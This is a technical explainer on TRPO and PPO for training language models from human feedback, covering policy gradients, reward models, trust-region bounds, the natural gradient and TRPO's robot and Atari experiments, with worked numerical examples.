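# Trust Region Policy Optimization and Proximal Policy Optimization in training language models from human feedback

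## Policy gradients, reward models and the problem of step size

Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) are algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Both limit how much the system's behaviour can change in a single update. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO as a way to train neural networks to control simulated robots and play Atari games. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which aims for the same stability with much simpler code. PPO later became best known for its use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer.

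### A language model as a policy

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a sequence of states and actions. In each state the learner picks an action, receives a reward (often zero) and moves to a new state. The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the learner picks action $a$ in state $s$. Its adjustable parameters, $\theta$, are the weights if the policy is a neural network.

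A language model fits this description fairly easily because it already produces text by drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution. In *Lecture 3* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert matches the terms roughly as follows.

| Term | For a language model |
|---|---|
| State $s_t$ | The prompt plus the tokens generated so far |
| Action $a_t$ | The next token |
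| Policy $\pi_\theta$ | The model's distribution over next tokens |
| Transition | The new token joins the end of the text, with no chance involved |
| Episode | One prompt and one complete response |
| Reward | A score for the finished response |

The return is the total reward still to come from step $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Work on language models usually sets it to 1 because, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, training aims at a good response as a whole rather than good individual tokens. With $\gamma = 1$ and no reward except the final score, the return at every token equals that score.

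Three expected returns follow from this. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the policy carries on from there. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then carrying on. The advantage is the difference,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

or how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state.

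Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the policy answers with a single token, either "Canberra" with probability 0.6 or "Sydney" with probability 0.4. The right answer scores 1 and the wrong one 0. The value of the prompt is then 0.6, and the advantages are +0.4 for "Canberra" and −0.6 for "Sydney". The advantages sum to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities, as they do for any prompt.

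### Where the score comes from

A short program could check whether a model has correctly named the capital of Australia, but no such program exists for most of what people ask of a language model, so the score has to come from human judgment. Reinforcement learning needs so many attempts that having a person score each one would be far too expensive. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, instead fitted a second network, the reward model, to a modest number of human comparisons and used it to score the attempts. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. Between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per experiment was enough to learn most of the robot and Atari tasks. The researchers used TRPO to train the policy on the robot tasks.

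The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$, with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, it gives the probability that a person prefers the first:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of one point predicts a 73% preference and a lead of two points 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

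$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

over all the comparisons. Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding 100 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

The recipe for language models puts this between two other steps. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions. First came supervised fine-tuning: human labelers wrote model answers, and the network learned to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts. Next, labelers ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings, on about 33,000 prompts. In the last step the fine-tuned model generated responses to about 31,000 prompts,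 with no human labels at all, and PPO adjusted its weights to raise the reward model's score. (Most implementations also subtract a penalty for drifting from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this last step.)

### The policy gradient

The aim of the last step is to raise the expected score. Write $\tau$ for a whole episode, $R(\tau)$ for its total reward and $p_\theta(\tau)$ for its probability under the current weights. The objective is

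$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau).$$

There are far too many possible responses to compute this sum exactly. We can estimate $J$ by sampling responses and averaging their scores, but improving the policy requires the gradient of $J$, which gives the direction in which to change the weights. Differentiating gives $\sum_\tau \nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$, which is no longer an average we can estimate by sampling, because $\nabla_\theta p_\theta$ is not a probability distribution.

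The way out is an identity from calculus, the log-derivative trick: $\nabla_\theta p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$. Substituting it puts the probability back in front, and the sum becomes an average over sampled episodes again:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The log-probability of an episode is a sum of three parts, for the starting state, the policy's choices and the transitions. As *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out, the first and last do not depend on $\theta$ and drop out. What remains is

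$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Each term in the sum multiplies the reward by the direction in parameter space that makes one sampled token more likely. The formula doesn't require the gradient of the reward, so the reward model only has to return a number.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the name REINFORCE to algorithms that estimate this gradient from samples. The name is an acronym for the update rule, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility", or in symbols

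$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $b$ a baseline. Williams proved that, with one step size for all weights, the average update equals the true gradient times $\alpha$. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, built a more general approach on the same gradient, with a policy that has its own network, separate from any estimate of value.

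The baseline can be any number that does not depend on the action sampled. Subtracting it leaves the average update alone, because

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Subtracting a baseline does change how much single-sample gradient estimates vary around that average. In the Australian example, let one parameter control the policy, with $\pi_\theta(\text{Canberra}) = \sigma(\theta) = 0.6$. The true gradient is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. Without a baseline, a sample of "Canberra" gives an estimate of 0.4 and a sample of "Sydney" gives 0, so the wrong answer leaves the policy unchanged. With a baseline of 0.6, the value in this example, the estimates are 0.16 for "Canberra" and 0.36 for "Sydney". Both now raise the probability of "Canberra". The average is still 0.24, but the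 variance falls by three quarters, from 0.0384 to 0.0096.

A badly chosen baseline can increase the variance. Setting $b = 2$ in the same example keeps the average at 0.24 but multiplies the variance by 16. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) accordingly claims only that baselines often reduce variance. Some centring is almost necessary with a reward model, because its zero point is arbitrary. If every response scored around 100, REINFORCE without a baseline would push up the probability of whatever it sampled, good or bad, and only the average over a huge batch would distinguish good responses from bad ones. Williams had no theory for choosing between baselines, but found in experiments that an adaptive one could speed up learning greatly.

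With the value as baseline, $r - b$ becomes an estimate of the advantage, $\hat{A}_t$, and the estimator takes the form from which PPO starts:

$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat{A}_t\big],$$

with $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ for the average over a batch. Plain REINFORCE gives every token of a response the same credit or blame, which Williams already saw as a reason for its slowness on tasks with many steps. PPO as usually applied to text estimates a separate advantage for each token. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), writes the language-model version of REINFORCE with a further division by the length of the response. The derivation above does not produce that factor, and its effect is to give a token in a short response more weight than a token in a long one.

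### Reusing a batch

Generating responses is slow, so taking several gradient steps on each batch would save time, but the formula above is valid only for the first. It averages over responses from the current policy, and after one step the current policy is no longer the one that generated the batch. Schulman and colleagues report in the PPO paper that repeated steps on the plain objective, $\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat{A}_t$, often lead to "destructively large policy updates". This can happen because the objective has no upper bound for a token with a negative advantage, and keeps rising as the token's probability goes to zero.

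Importance weighting is the standard correction. Call the version of the policy that generated the batch the sampling policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. For any quantity $f$ that depends on the action,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[f(a)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big[w(a)\, f(a)\big], \qquad w(a) = \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \,/\, \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s),$$

provided the sampling policy gives some probability to every action that the new policy might take. The factor $w(a)$ is the probability ratio. It equals 1 before the first step and moves away from 1 as the weights change.

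Suppose an update raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.6 to 0.8 and lowers that of "Sydney" from 0.4 to 0.2. The ratios of new to old probability are 1.33 and 0.5. Under the new policy, the average of the old advantages is $0.8 \times 0.4 - 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.2$. Weighting the old samples by the ratios gives the same average, $0.6 \times 1.33 \times 0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.2$. An objective that uses the sampling policy's data to estimate how well a different policy would perform is called a surrogate objective.

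The correction is exact on average but can be very inaccurate on a finite batch. If a token had probability 0.01 under the sampling policy and has 0.5 under the new one, its ratio is 50, and a single sample of it can dominate the estimate. The estimate is therefore reliable only while the two policies remain close.

"Close" needs a measure, and two are in common use. The total variation distance between distributions $p$ and $q$ is half the sum of the absolute differences,

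$$D_{\text{TV}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

For the update above it is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2$. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with nothing in common. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

in units of nats when the logarithm is natural. From the old policy to the new one it comes to $0.6 \log(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 \log(0.4/0.2) \approx 0.105$ nats. In the other direction it is about 0.092, so KL divergence is not a true distance, and the order of the arguments matters. The square of the total variation distance never exceeds the KL divergence (here 0.04 against 0.105), an inequality that TRPO's theory relies on.

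The sampling policy and the reference model are easy to confuse because both are earlier versions of the model in training. The sampling policy changes with each new batch, while the reference model stays frozen throughout reinforcement learning. Limiting the distance from the sampling policy therefore restricts how much the model can change in one update, but not how much it can change over many updates.

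### A direction but no distance

The gradient shows the direction in which a small enough change to the weights improves the policy, but Schulman and colleagues point out in the TRPO paper that it does not show how large a step to take. Steps of the same size in the weights can also change behaviour by very different amounts. Fragkiadaki's lecture slides *Natural Policy Gradients* (2020) illustrate this with the same kind of one-parameter policy as in the Australian example. Lowering $\theta$ from 6 to 4 reduces the probability of the first action from 0.998 to 0.982, a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats. Lowering it from 1 to −1 reduces the probability from 0.73 to 0.27, a KL divergence of about 0.46 nats. In a network with billions of weights, nobody can tell by inspection whether a step will change the policy a little or a lot.

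A bad step does less damage in supervised learning than in reinforcement learning, because the training data do not depend on the network's weights. The next batch is as good as the last and corrects the network. In reinforcement learning, the policy collects its own data. Fragkiadaki explains that a step too far produces a bad policy, which then collects the next batch, and performance may never recover. OpenAI's teaching page *Trust Region Policy Optimization* also warns that one bad step can collapse a policy's performance.

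All prompts share the same weights, so a large step made for other prompts might lower the probability of "Canberra" from 0.6 to 0.001. Only one response in a thousand would then contain the right answer. The true gradient would still point in the right direction, but its size, $0.001 \times 0.999$, would be about 240 times smaller than it was at 0.6, so the policy would improve very slowly.

Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*, ran REINFORCE with 800 randomly chosen step sizes in a small two-dimensional world, where a nearby goal was worth 1 point and a distant one was worth 10. With step sizes below the best one, learning took longer but usually succeeded, while above it, training times rose sharply and the chance of finding a good policy fell. PPO showed the same pattern, both in this world and on a simulated walking robot.

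Jordan and colleagues found that the runs that failed were those whose policies became nearly deterministic too early and so stopped trying alternatives. This differs somewhat from the usual explanation of overshooting, since performance also dropped sharply at times in successful runs, which then recovered. They conclude that a guarantee against getting worse, which trust-region methods aim for, is not enough, because a policy can improve by committing fully to a mediocre action and then stay stuck there. The experiments used small networks on two tasks, and some networks failed even with small steps, so it is an open question how far the diagnosis applies to language models.

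Very small steps would avoid a collapse in performance, but they would waste most of the information in each batch, which takes a lot of computation to produce. TRPO and PPO are designed to take the largest step that is still safe, and both measure its size by the change in the policy's probabilities rather than in its weights.

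## The trust region: how TRPO bounds a policy update

TRPO starts from a theorem that bounds the surrogate objective's error based on the distance between the new policy and the sampling policy. The practical algorithm departs from the theorem in several places, and most of the evidence that it works is experimental.

### Comparing two policies

Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$. The performance difference identity, which Kakade and Langford (2002) proved in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, gives the exact gap between any two policies:

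$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi'}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi}(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The improvement from the old policy $\pi$ to the new policy $\pi'$ equals, on average, the discounted sum of the old policy's advantages for the actions $\pi'$ takes. This follows because $A^\pi(s_t,a_t)$ equals $r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$ on average. In the discounted sum, every value term cancels except the first, which leaves the new policy's return minus $V^\pi(s_0)$, and the average of $V^\pi(s_0)$ is $J(\pi)$.

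Grouping the terms by state instead of by time step gives

$$J(\pi') = J(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_{\pi'}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, A^\pi(s,a),$$

where $\rho_{\pi'}(s)$ is the discounted number of times that the new policy can expect to visit state $s$. The sum over actions is no obstacle, since importance weighting can estimate it from the old policy's samples. The trouble is $\rho_{\pi'}$, because nobody knows which states a new policy will reach before running it. For a language model the states are partial responses, and a model with different weights writes different partial responses. Reweighting the old ones exactly would mean multiplying together the probability ratios of all the earlier tokens. Five hundred ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 145, so a few responses would soon dominate the estimate.

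The surrogate objective avoids this by keeping the old policy's visits:

$$L_\pi(\pi') = J(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_{\pi}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, A^\pi(s,a).$$

The surrogate objective has the same value and gradient as the true objective at $\pi' = \pi$, so a small enough step that raises the surrogate also raises the true objective.

A two-token response shows how the surrogate's error grows with the size of the update. Suppose the correct answer to a prompt is "Buenos Aires", which scores 1, and any other answer scores 0. The policy generates "Buenos" with probability 0.5 and then "Aires" with probability 0.5, so the expected score is 0.25 (with $\gamma = 1$). If an update raises both probabilities to 0.6, the true expected score rises by 0.11, to 0.36. The surrogate rises by only 0.10, because it still weights the second choice by the old probability of generating "Buenos". If both probabilities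 rise to 0.7 instead, the true gain is 0.24 and the surrogate gain is 0.20. Doubling the change in the probabilities quadruples the error, from 0.01 to 0.04.

The surrogate can also overestimate the true score. If an update raises the probability of "Buenos" to 0.6 but lowers that of "Aires" to 0.4, the surrogate stays the same while the true score falls to 0.24.

### Conservative policy iteration

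Kakade and Langford wanted a way to improve a policy without making it worse. The classical method, policy iteration, changes the policy to take the action with the highest estimated value in every state. The new policy is no worse than the old one if the values are exact. But if the estimates are wrong by up to $e$, the policy's value can drop by as much as $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$, which is 198 times $e$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99.

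Their alternative, conservative policy iteration, moves only part of the way towards a candidate policy $\pi'$:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a \mid s).$$

The new policy follows the candidate with probability $\alpha$ at each decision and otherwise acts as before. The candidate need not be better in every state. A positive average advantage over the states that the old policy visits is enough, provided $\alpha$ is small. In the slightly simplified form that Schulman and colleagues give in the TRPO paper, the guarantee is

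$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L_{\pi}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{2\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2, \qquad \epsilon = \max_s \Big|\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big]\Big|.$$

The gain in $L$ grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the penalty grows with $\alpha^2$, so some positive $\alpha$ always yields an improvement.

The improvement may be tiny. If rewards and performance are both scaled from 0 to 1, $\gamma = 0.99$, and the candidate policy's average advantage is 0.1, Kakade and Langford recommend $\alpha = 0.00025$. The new policy then follows the candidate in one decision out of 4,000, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

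Mixtures are also awkward for neural networks, because each update adds another network and the program has to keep all of them to sample an action. TRPO's theorem doesn't require the new policy to be a mixture.

### A bound for any pair of policies

Schulman and colleagues proved that a similar guarantee holds for any two stochastic policies once $\alpha$ stands for the largest total variation distance between them in any state:

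$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L_{\pi_{\text{old}}}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \alpha^2\,\frac{4\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \alpha = \max_s D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s), \pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state.

Their first proof shows why the error bound depends on $\alpha^2$. If two distributions are a total variation distance $\alpha$ apart, one can draw a sample from each so that the two samples agree with probability $1-\alpha$. The old and new policies can therefore generate episodes side by side, agreeing at each step with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first disagreement, because both policies have visited the same states up to that point. It is wrong only from the second disagreement onwards, and the probability of two disagreements is of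 order $\alpha^2$. In the Buenos Aires example, the policies differed by 0.1 at each of two steps, and the error was $0.1 \times 0.1$.

Since the squared total variation distance never exceeds the KL divergence, the same bound holds with KL:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L_{\pi_{\text{old}}}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C\, D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_{\text{new}}), \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

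where $D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}$ is the largest KL divergence in any state.

Now suppose that each update picks the policy that maximises the right-hand side. Call that side $M(\pi)$. At the old policy the KL divergence is zero and $L$ equals $J$, so $M(\pi_{\text{old}}) = J(\pi_{\text{old}})$. The maximum is at least as high as the value at any one point, so

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge M(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge M(\pi_{\text{old}}) = J(\pi_{\text{old}}).$$

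True performance therefore cannot fall from one update to the next. The argument is an instance of minorisation-maximisation, a general technique that replaces a function that is hard to optimise with a lower bound equal to it at the current point, and then maximises the bound.

The guarantee applies to expected return under whatever reward is used. If that reward comes from a flawed reward model, the theorem shows only that the expected score from that model won't fall.

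### How large the penalty is

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest advantage of 1, the constant is

$$C = \frac{4 \times 1 \times 0.99}{0.01^2} = 39{,}600.$$

An update with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats in its most changed state then carries a penalty of 396. Under these assumptions, the performance difference identity implies that no policy can be more than $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ better than the old one, so the bound is useless for an update of that size.

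The bound also supports only small policy updates. Shifting a probability $\alpha$ in every state raises the surrogate by at most $200\alpha$, while the total variation form of the penalty is $39{,}600\,\alpha^2$. The gain minus the penalty is largest at $\alpha \approx 0.0025$. Even when every state offers the greatest possible gain, the best guarantee therefore comes from moving about a quarter of a percentage point of probability, for an improvement of about 0.25 on a scale that goes up to 100. Schulman and colleagues accept that steps of the theoretical size would be very small.

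Pinsker's inequality, $D_{\text{TV}}^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}$, is sharper but only halves the constant, to 19,800. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the same bound to compare current methods for language models. It uses Pinsker's form and also writes the trust region directly as a limit on total variation distance. With $\gamma = 1$, the usual setting for text, $C$ is infinite, so a separate bound for responses of finite length is needed.

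### Where TRPO leaves the theorem

TRPO puts a limit on the distance where the theorem has a penalty:

$$\max_\theta\; L_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar{D}_{\text{KL}}(\theta_{\text{old}}, \theta) \le \delta.$$

The policies that satisfy the limit form the trust region. Reducing $C$ by hand would also permit larger steps, but Schulman and colleagues found it hard to choose a coefficient that worked robustly. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues add that no single coefficient does well across different problems, or even throughout one problem, because conditions change as the policy learns. A limit $\delta$ is easier to reuse across problems because it directly sets how much the behaviour may change.

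The bar over $D_{\text{KL}}$ marks another change, from the maximum over states to the average over the states that the old policy visits. The maximum can't be checked when most states never occur in the batch. The average is easy to estimate, but it allows the policy to change a lot in some states. For example, a KL divergence of 1 nat in one state out of a hundred is within a limit of 0.01 if the policy doesn't change in the other 99.

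The theorem also requires exact advantages, whereas TRPO estimates them from sampled returns. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016) shows that the guarantee still holds if the penalty coefficient in each state rises in proportion to the largest error in the advantage estimates there. The guarantee therefore allows only small steps when the estimates are poor.

After these changes the theorem no longer guarantees that an update improves the policy. Achiam did, however, recover part of the justification with a bound that has the average distance in it from the start. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state it as

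$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\bar{A} - \frac{2\gamma\epsilon'}{1-\gamma}\,\bar{D}_{\text{TV}}\Big).$$

Here $\bar{A}$ is the new policy's average advantage and $\bar{D}_{\text{TV}}$ is the average total variation distance between the two policies. Both averages run over the states that the old policy visits, with later visits discounted. The factor $\epsilon'$ is the largest absolute value of the new policy's average advantage in any single state. A state that the old policy seldom visits now adds little to the penalty. The earlier theorem follows from this one because $\epsilon'$ is at most $2\alpha\epsilon$.

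For TRPO the bound implies a limit on the damage that one update can do. The old policy always lies inside the trust region, and its average advantage over itself is zero, so the best policy in the region has an average advantage of at least zero. What remains is the penalty, and Pinsker's inequality turns it into

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \ge -\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon'}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

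Achiam and colleagues present this bound as a tighter link between theory and practice, and it does use the average KL divergence that TRPO actually limits. But at $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ it allows performance to fall by about $1{,}400\,\epsilon'$, while the performance difference identity alone rules out any fall greater than $100\,\epsilon'$. The new bound improves on that limit only when $\delta$ is below about 0.00005, some 200 times smaller than the value in the TRPO experiments, so the evidence that TRPO works at 0.01 is experimental.

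### The natural gradient

Even the relaxed problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so TRPO approximates both parts of it near the old weights. With $\Delta = \theta - \theta_{\text{old}}$, the surrogate becomes a straight line and the KL divergence a parabola:

$$L(\theta) \approx L(\theta_{\text{old}}) + g^{\top}\Delta, \qquad \bar{D}_{\text{KL}}(\theta_{\text{old}}, \theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top} F \Delta.$$

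Here $g$ is the ordinary policy gradient. The KL divergence has no linear term because it is at its minimum, zero, when the policy has not moved. The matrix $F$ holds its second derivatives. It is also the Fisher information matrix, the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)^{\top}$ over states and actions, and it records how strongly each combination of weight changes affects the policy's probabilities. The best step within the limit is

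$$\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^{\top}F^{-1}g}}\; F^{-1}g.$$

If the limit applied to the length of $\Delta$ instead, the solution would point along $g$, as in plain gradient ascent. Multiplying by $F^{-1}$ makes the step longer in directions that barely affect behaviour and shorter in directions that affect it strongly.

The direction $F^{-1}g$ is the natural gradient, which *A Natural Policy Gradient* (Kakade, 2001) brought to reinforcement learning. Kakade objected that the ordinary gradient depends on an arbitrary choice of parameters. Rescaling a parameter, as if switching from metres to centimetres, changes the direction of the update even though the set of possible policies stays the same. The Fisher matrix gives the same distance between two distributions whichever parameters describe them.

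Kakade tested the idea in a world with two states, where staying in the first gave a reward of 1 per step and staying in the second gave 2. The policy began by spending 80% of its time in the first state. The ordinary gradient weights learning in each state by the time spent there, so the policy learned to stay in the first state sooner than in the second. The share of time it spent in the second state fell from 0.2 to as low as $10^{-7}$ before recovering. The natural gradient reached the best policy about $10^7$ times faster. Both runs used exact gradients, so sampling noise did not cause the difference.

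In Tetris, the natural gradient improved steadily while the ordinary gradient did badly. The natural gradient also avoided the collapse that greedy policy iteration suffers in that game after a good start. In a smaller version of the game, the ordinary gradient eventually reached the same score, so in that version the natural gradient's benefit was speed.

In Kakade's method, the user chooses the step length. TRPO computes it from $\delta$ at every update and then checks the result.

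### One update, step by step

1. Run the current policy to collect a batch of states, actions and rewards, and estimate the advantage of each action from the rewards that followed it.

2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the surrogate objective by ordinary backpropagation.

3. Set up a routine that multiplies $F$ by any vector $v$. For a network with $n$ weights $F$ has $n^2$ entries, which comes to more than a billion for the 33,500 weights of the Atari networks in the TRPO paper, so the program never builds the matrix. It differentiates the average KL divergence once, takes the dot product of the result with $v$, and differentiates again. The outcome is $Fv$, at about the cost of one gradient.

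4. Solve $Fx = g$ by the conjugate gradient method, which improves an approximate solution of a system of linear equations with one matrix-vector product per round. Schulman and colleagues found ten rounds enough. Ten products on the full batch would take more than 90% of the computation, so they used a tenth of the data for this part, which brought its cost down to that of about one extra gradient.

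5. Choose the length of the step. Moving by $\beta x$ changes the approximate KL divergence by $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2 x^{\top}Fx$, and setting this equal to $\delta$ gives $\beta = \sqrt{2\delta / x^{\top}Fx}$. With $x = F^{-1}g$ this is the formula above.

6. Search backwards along the line. Compute the actual KL divergence and the actual surrogate at the new weights. If the KL divergence is over the limit or the surrogate has not improved, shorten the step and try again.

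The program then throws the batch away and collects a new one with the updated policy.

The last step is needed because the straight line and the parabola are only approximations. Schulman and colleagues report that without it, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that ruined the policy. The version of TRPO on OpenAI's teaching page multiplies the step by 0.8 after each rejected attempt, although the first attempt is usually accepted, according to the page. It also adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to $F$ for numerical stability, much as Kakade had done to keep $F$ invertible when a policy became nearly deterministic.

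### A policy with one parameter

Take a policy with two actions, where $p = \sigma(\theta)$ is the probability of the first. The Fisher matrix is then a single number, $p(1-p)$. The gradient is $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the two actions' advantages, so the natural gradient is just that difference, whatever $p$ is. In the full TRPO step even the difference cancels except for its sign, and what is left is

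$$\Delta\theta = \pm\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{p(1-p)}}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, the proposed changes are as follows.

| Starting $p$ | Direction | Change in $\theta$ | New $p$ | Actual KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up | 0.28 | 0.570 | 0.010 |
| 0.99 | up | 1.42 | 0.998 | 0.007 |
| 0.99 | down | 1.42 | 0.960 | 0.017 |
| 0.99 | down, after one shortening | 1.14 | 0.969 | 0.0096 |

The parameter moves five times as far at $p = 0.99$ as at $p = 0.5$, because near certainty a given change in $\theta$ has less effect on the probabilities. Ordinary gradient ascent moves the parameter less at 0.99, because the gradient there is 25 times smaller.

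At a probability of 0.5, the parabola is almost exact. At 0.99, it underestimates the KL divergence caused by a step that lowers the probability, because the policy becomes more sensitive as the probability falls. The first proposed step exceeds the limit by two thirds, and multiplying it by 0.8 brings it within the limit. If the step raises the probability instead, the parabola overestimates the divergence, which reaches only two thirds of the limit.

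In the previous section's example, the policy gives the right answer with probability $p = 0.001$ and has a tiny gradient. TRPO would propose a change in $\theta$ of about 4.5, shorten it three times, and end near $p = 0.01$, a tenfold rise in one update. This assumes that the batch contains a right answer. A batch of 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of containing none, and rescaling the gradient cannot make up for that.

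The limit also applies to each update separately. Ten upward steps from $p = 0.5$, each within 0.01 nats of the policy before it, take $p$ to about 0.985. The KL divergence from the starting policy is then about 1.4 nats, or 140 times the limit.

### Robots and Atari games

Schulman and colleagues tested TRPO on three simulated robots, each with a few joints and moving in a plane: a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The reward was forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. It also included a bonus for staying upright for the hopper, and a penalty for hitting the ground hard for the walker. The policies were small networks with 364, 4,806 and 8,206 parameters. Each run had 200 updates, with $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, on batches of 50,000 simulated steps for the swimmer and a million for the other two. They also used the classic task of balancing a pole on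 a cart as an easy baseline.

TRPO has two versions. The "single path" version estimates advantages from whole episodes. The "vine" version returns the simulator to selected states along an episode and tries several actions from each. This gives less noisy estimates but requires a simulator that can restart from any state.

Both versions of TRPO solved all four problems and found the best solutions of any method compared, averaged over five runs. The most informative comparison was with the natural gradient using a fixed step coefficient, which follows the same direction as TRPO and differs only in how it sets the step length. The researchers tried step sizes in factors of three and kept the best. This method did well on the two easier problems, but it never found a gait that moved the hopper or the walker forward. This is good evidence that the limit on KL divergence matters, not just the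 natural gradient direction, although it comes from two tasks with five runs each.

"Trust Region Policy Optimization" tested a constraint on the maximum KL divergence only on the cart and pole, the one problem where it was tractable. Learning was a little slower than with the constraint on the average, but otherwise much the same. Using the average therefore did no harm there, but the problem was very easy, with a policy of six parameters.

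The Atari experiments in "Trust Region Policy Optimization" trained policies with 33,500 parameters on seven games, using only screen images as input. The 500 updates took about 30 hours on a 16-core computer. The table compares the scores with those of an expert human, deep Q-learning (which learns the value of each action and picks the best) and UCC-I, a method that trains a network to imitate a slow planner.

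| Game | Human | Deep Q-learning | UCC-I | TRPO, single path | TRPO, vine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7,456 | 4,092 | 5,702 | 1,425 | 860 |
| Breakout | 31 | 168 | 380 | 10.8 | 34.2 |
| Enduro | 368 | 470 | 741 | 535 | 431 |
| Pong | −3 | 20 | 21 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Q*bert | 18,900 | 1,952 | 20,025 | 1,974 | 7,733 |
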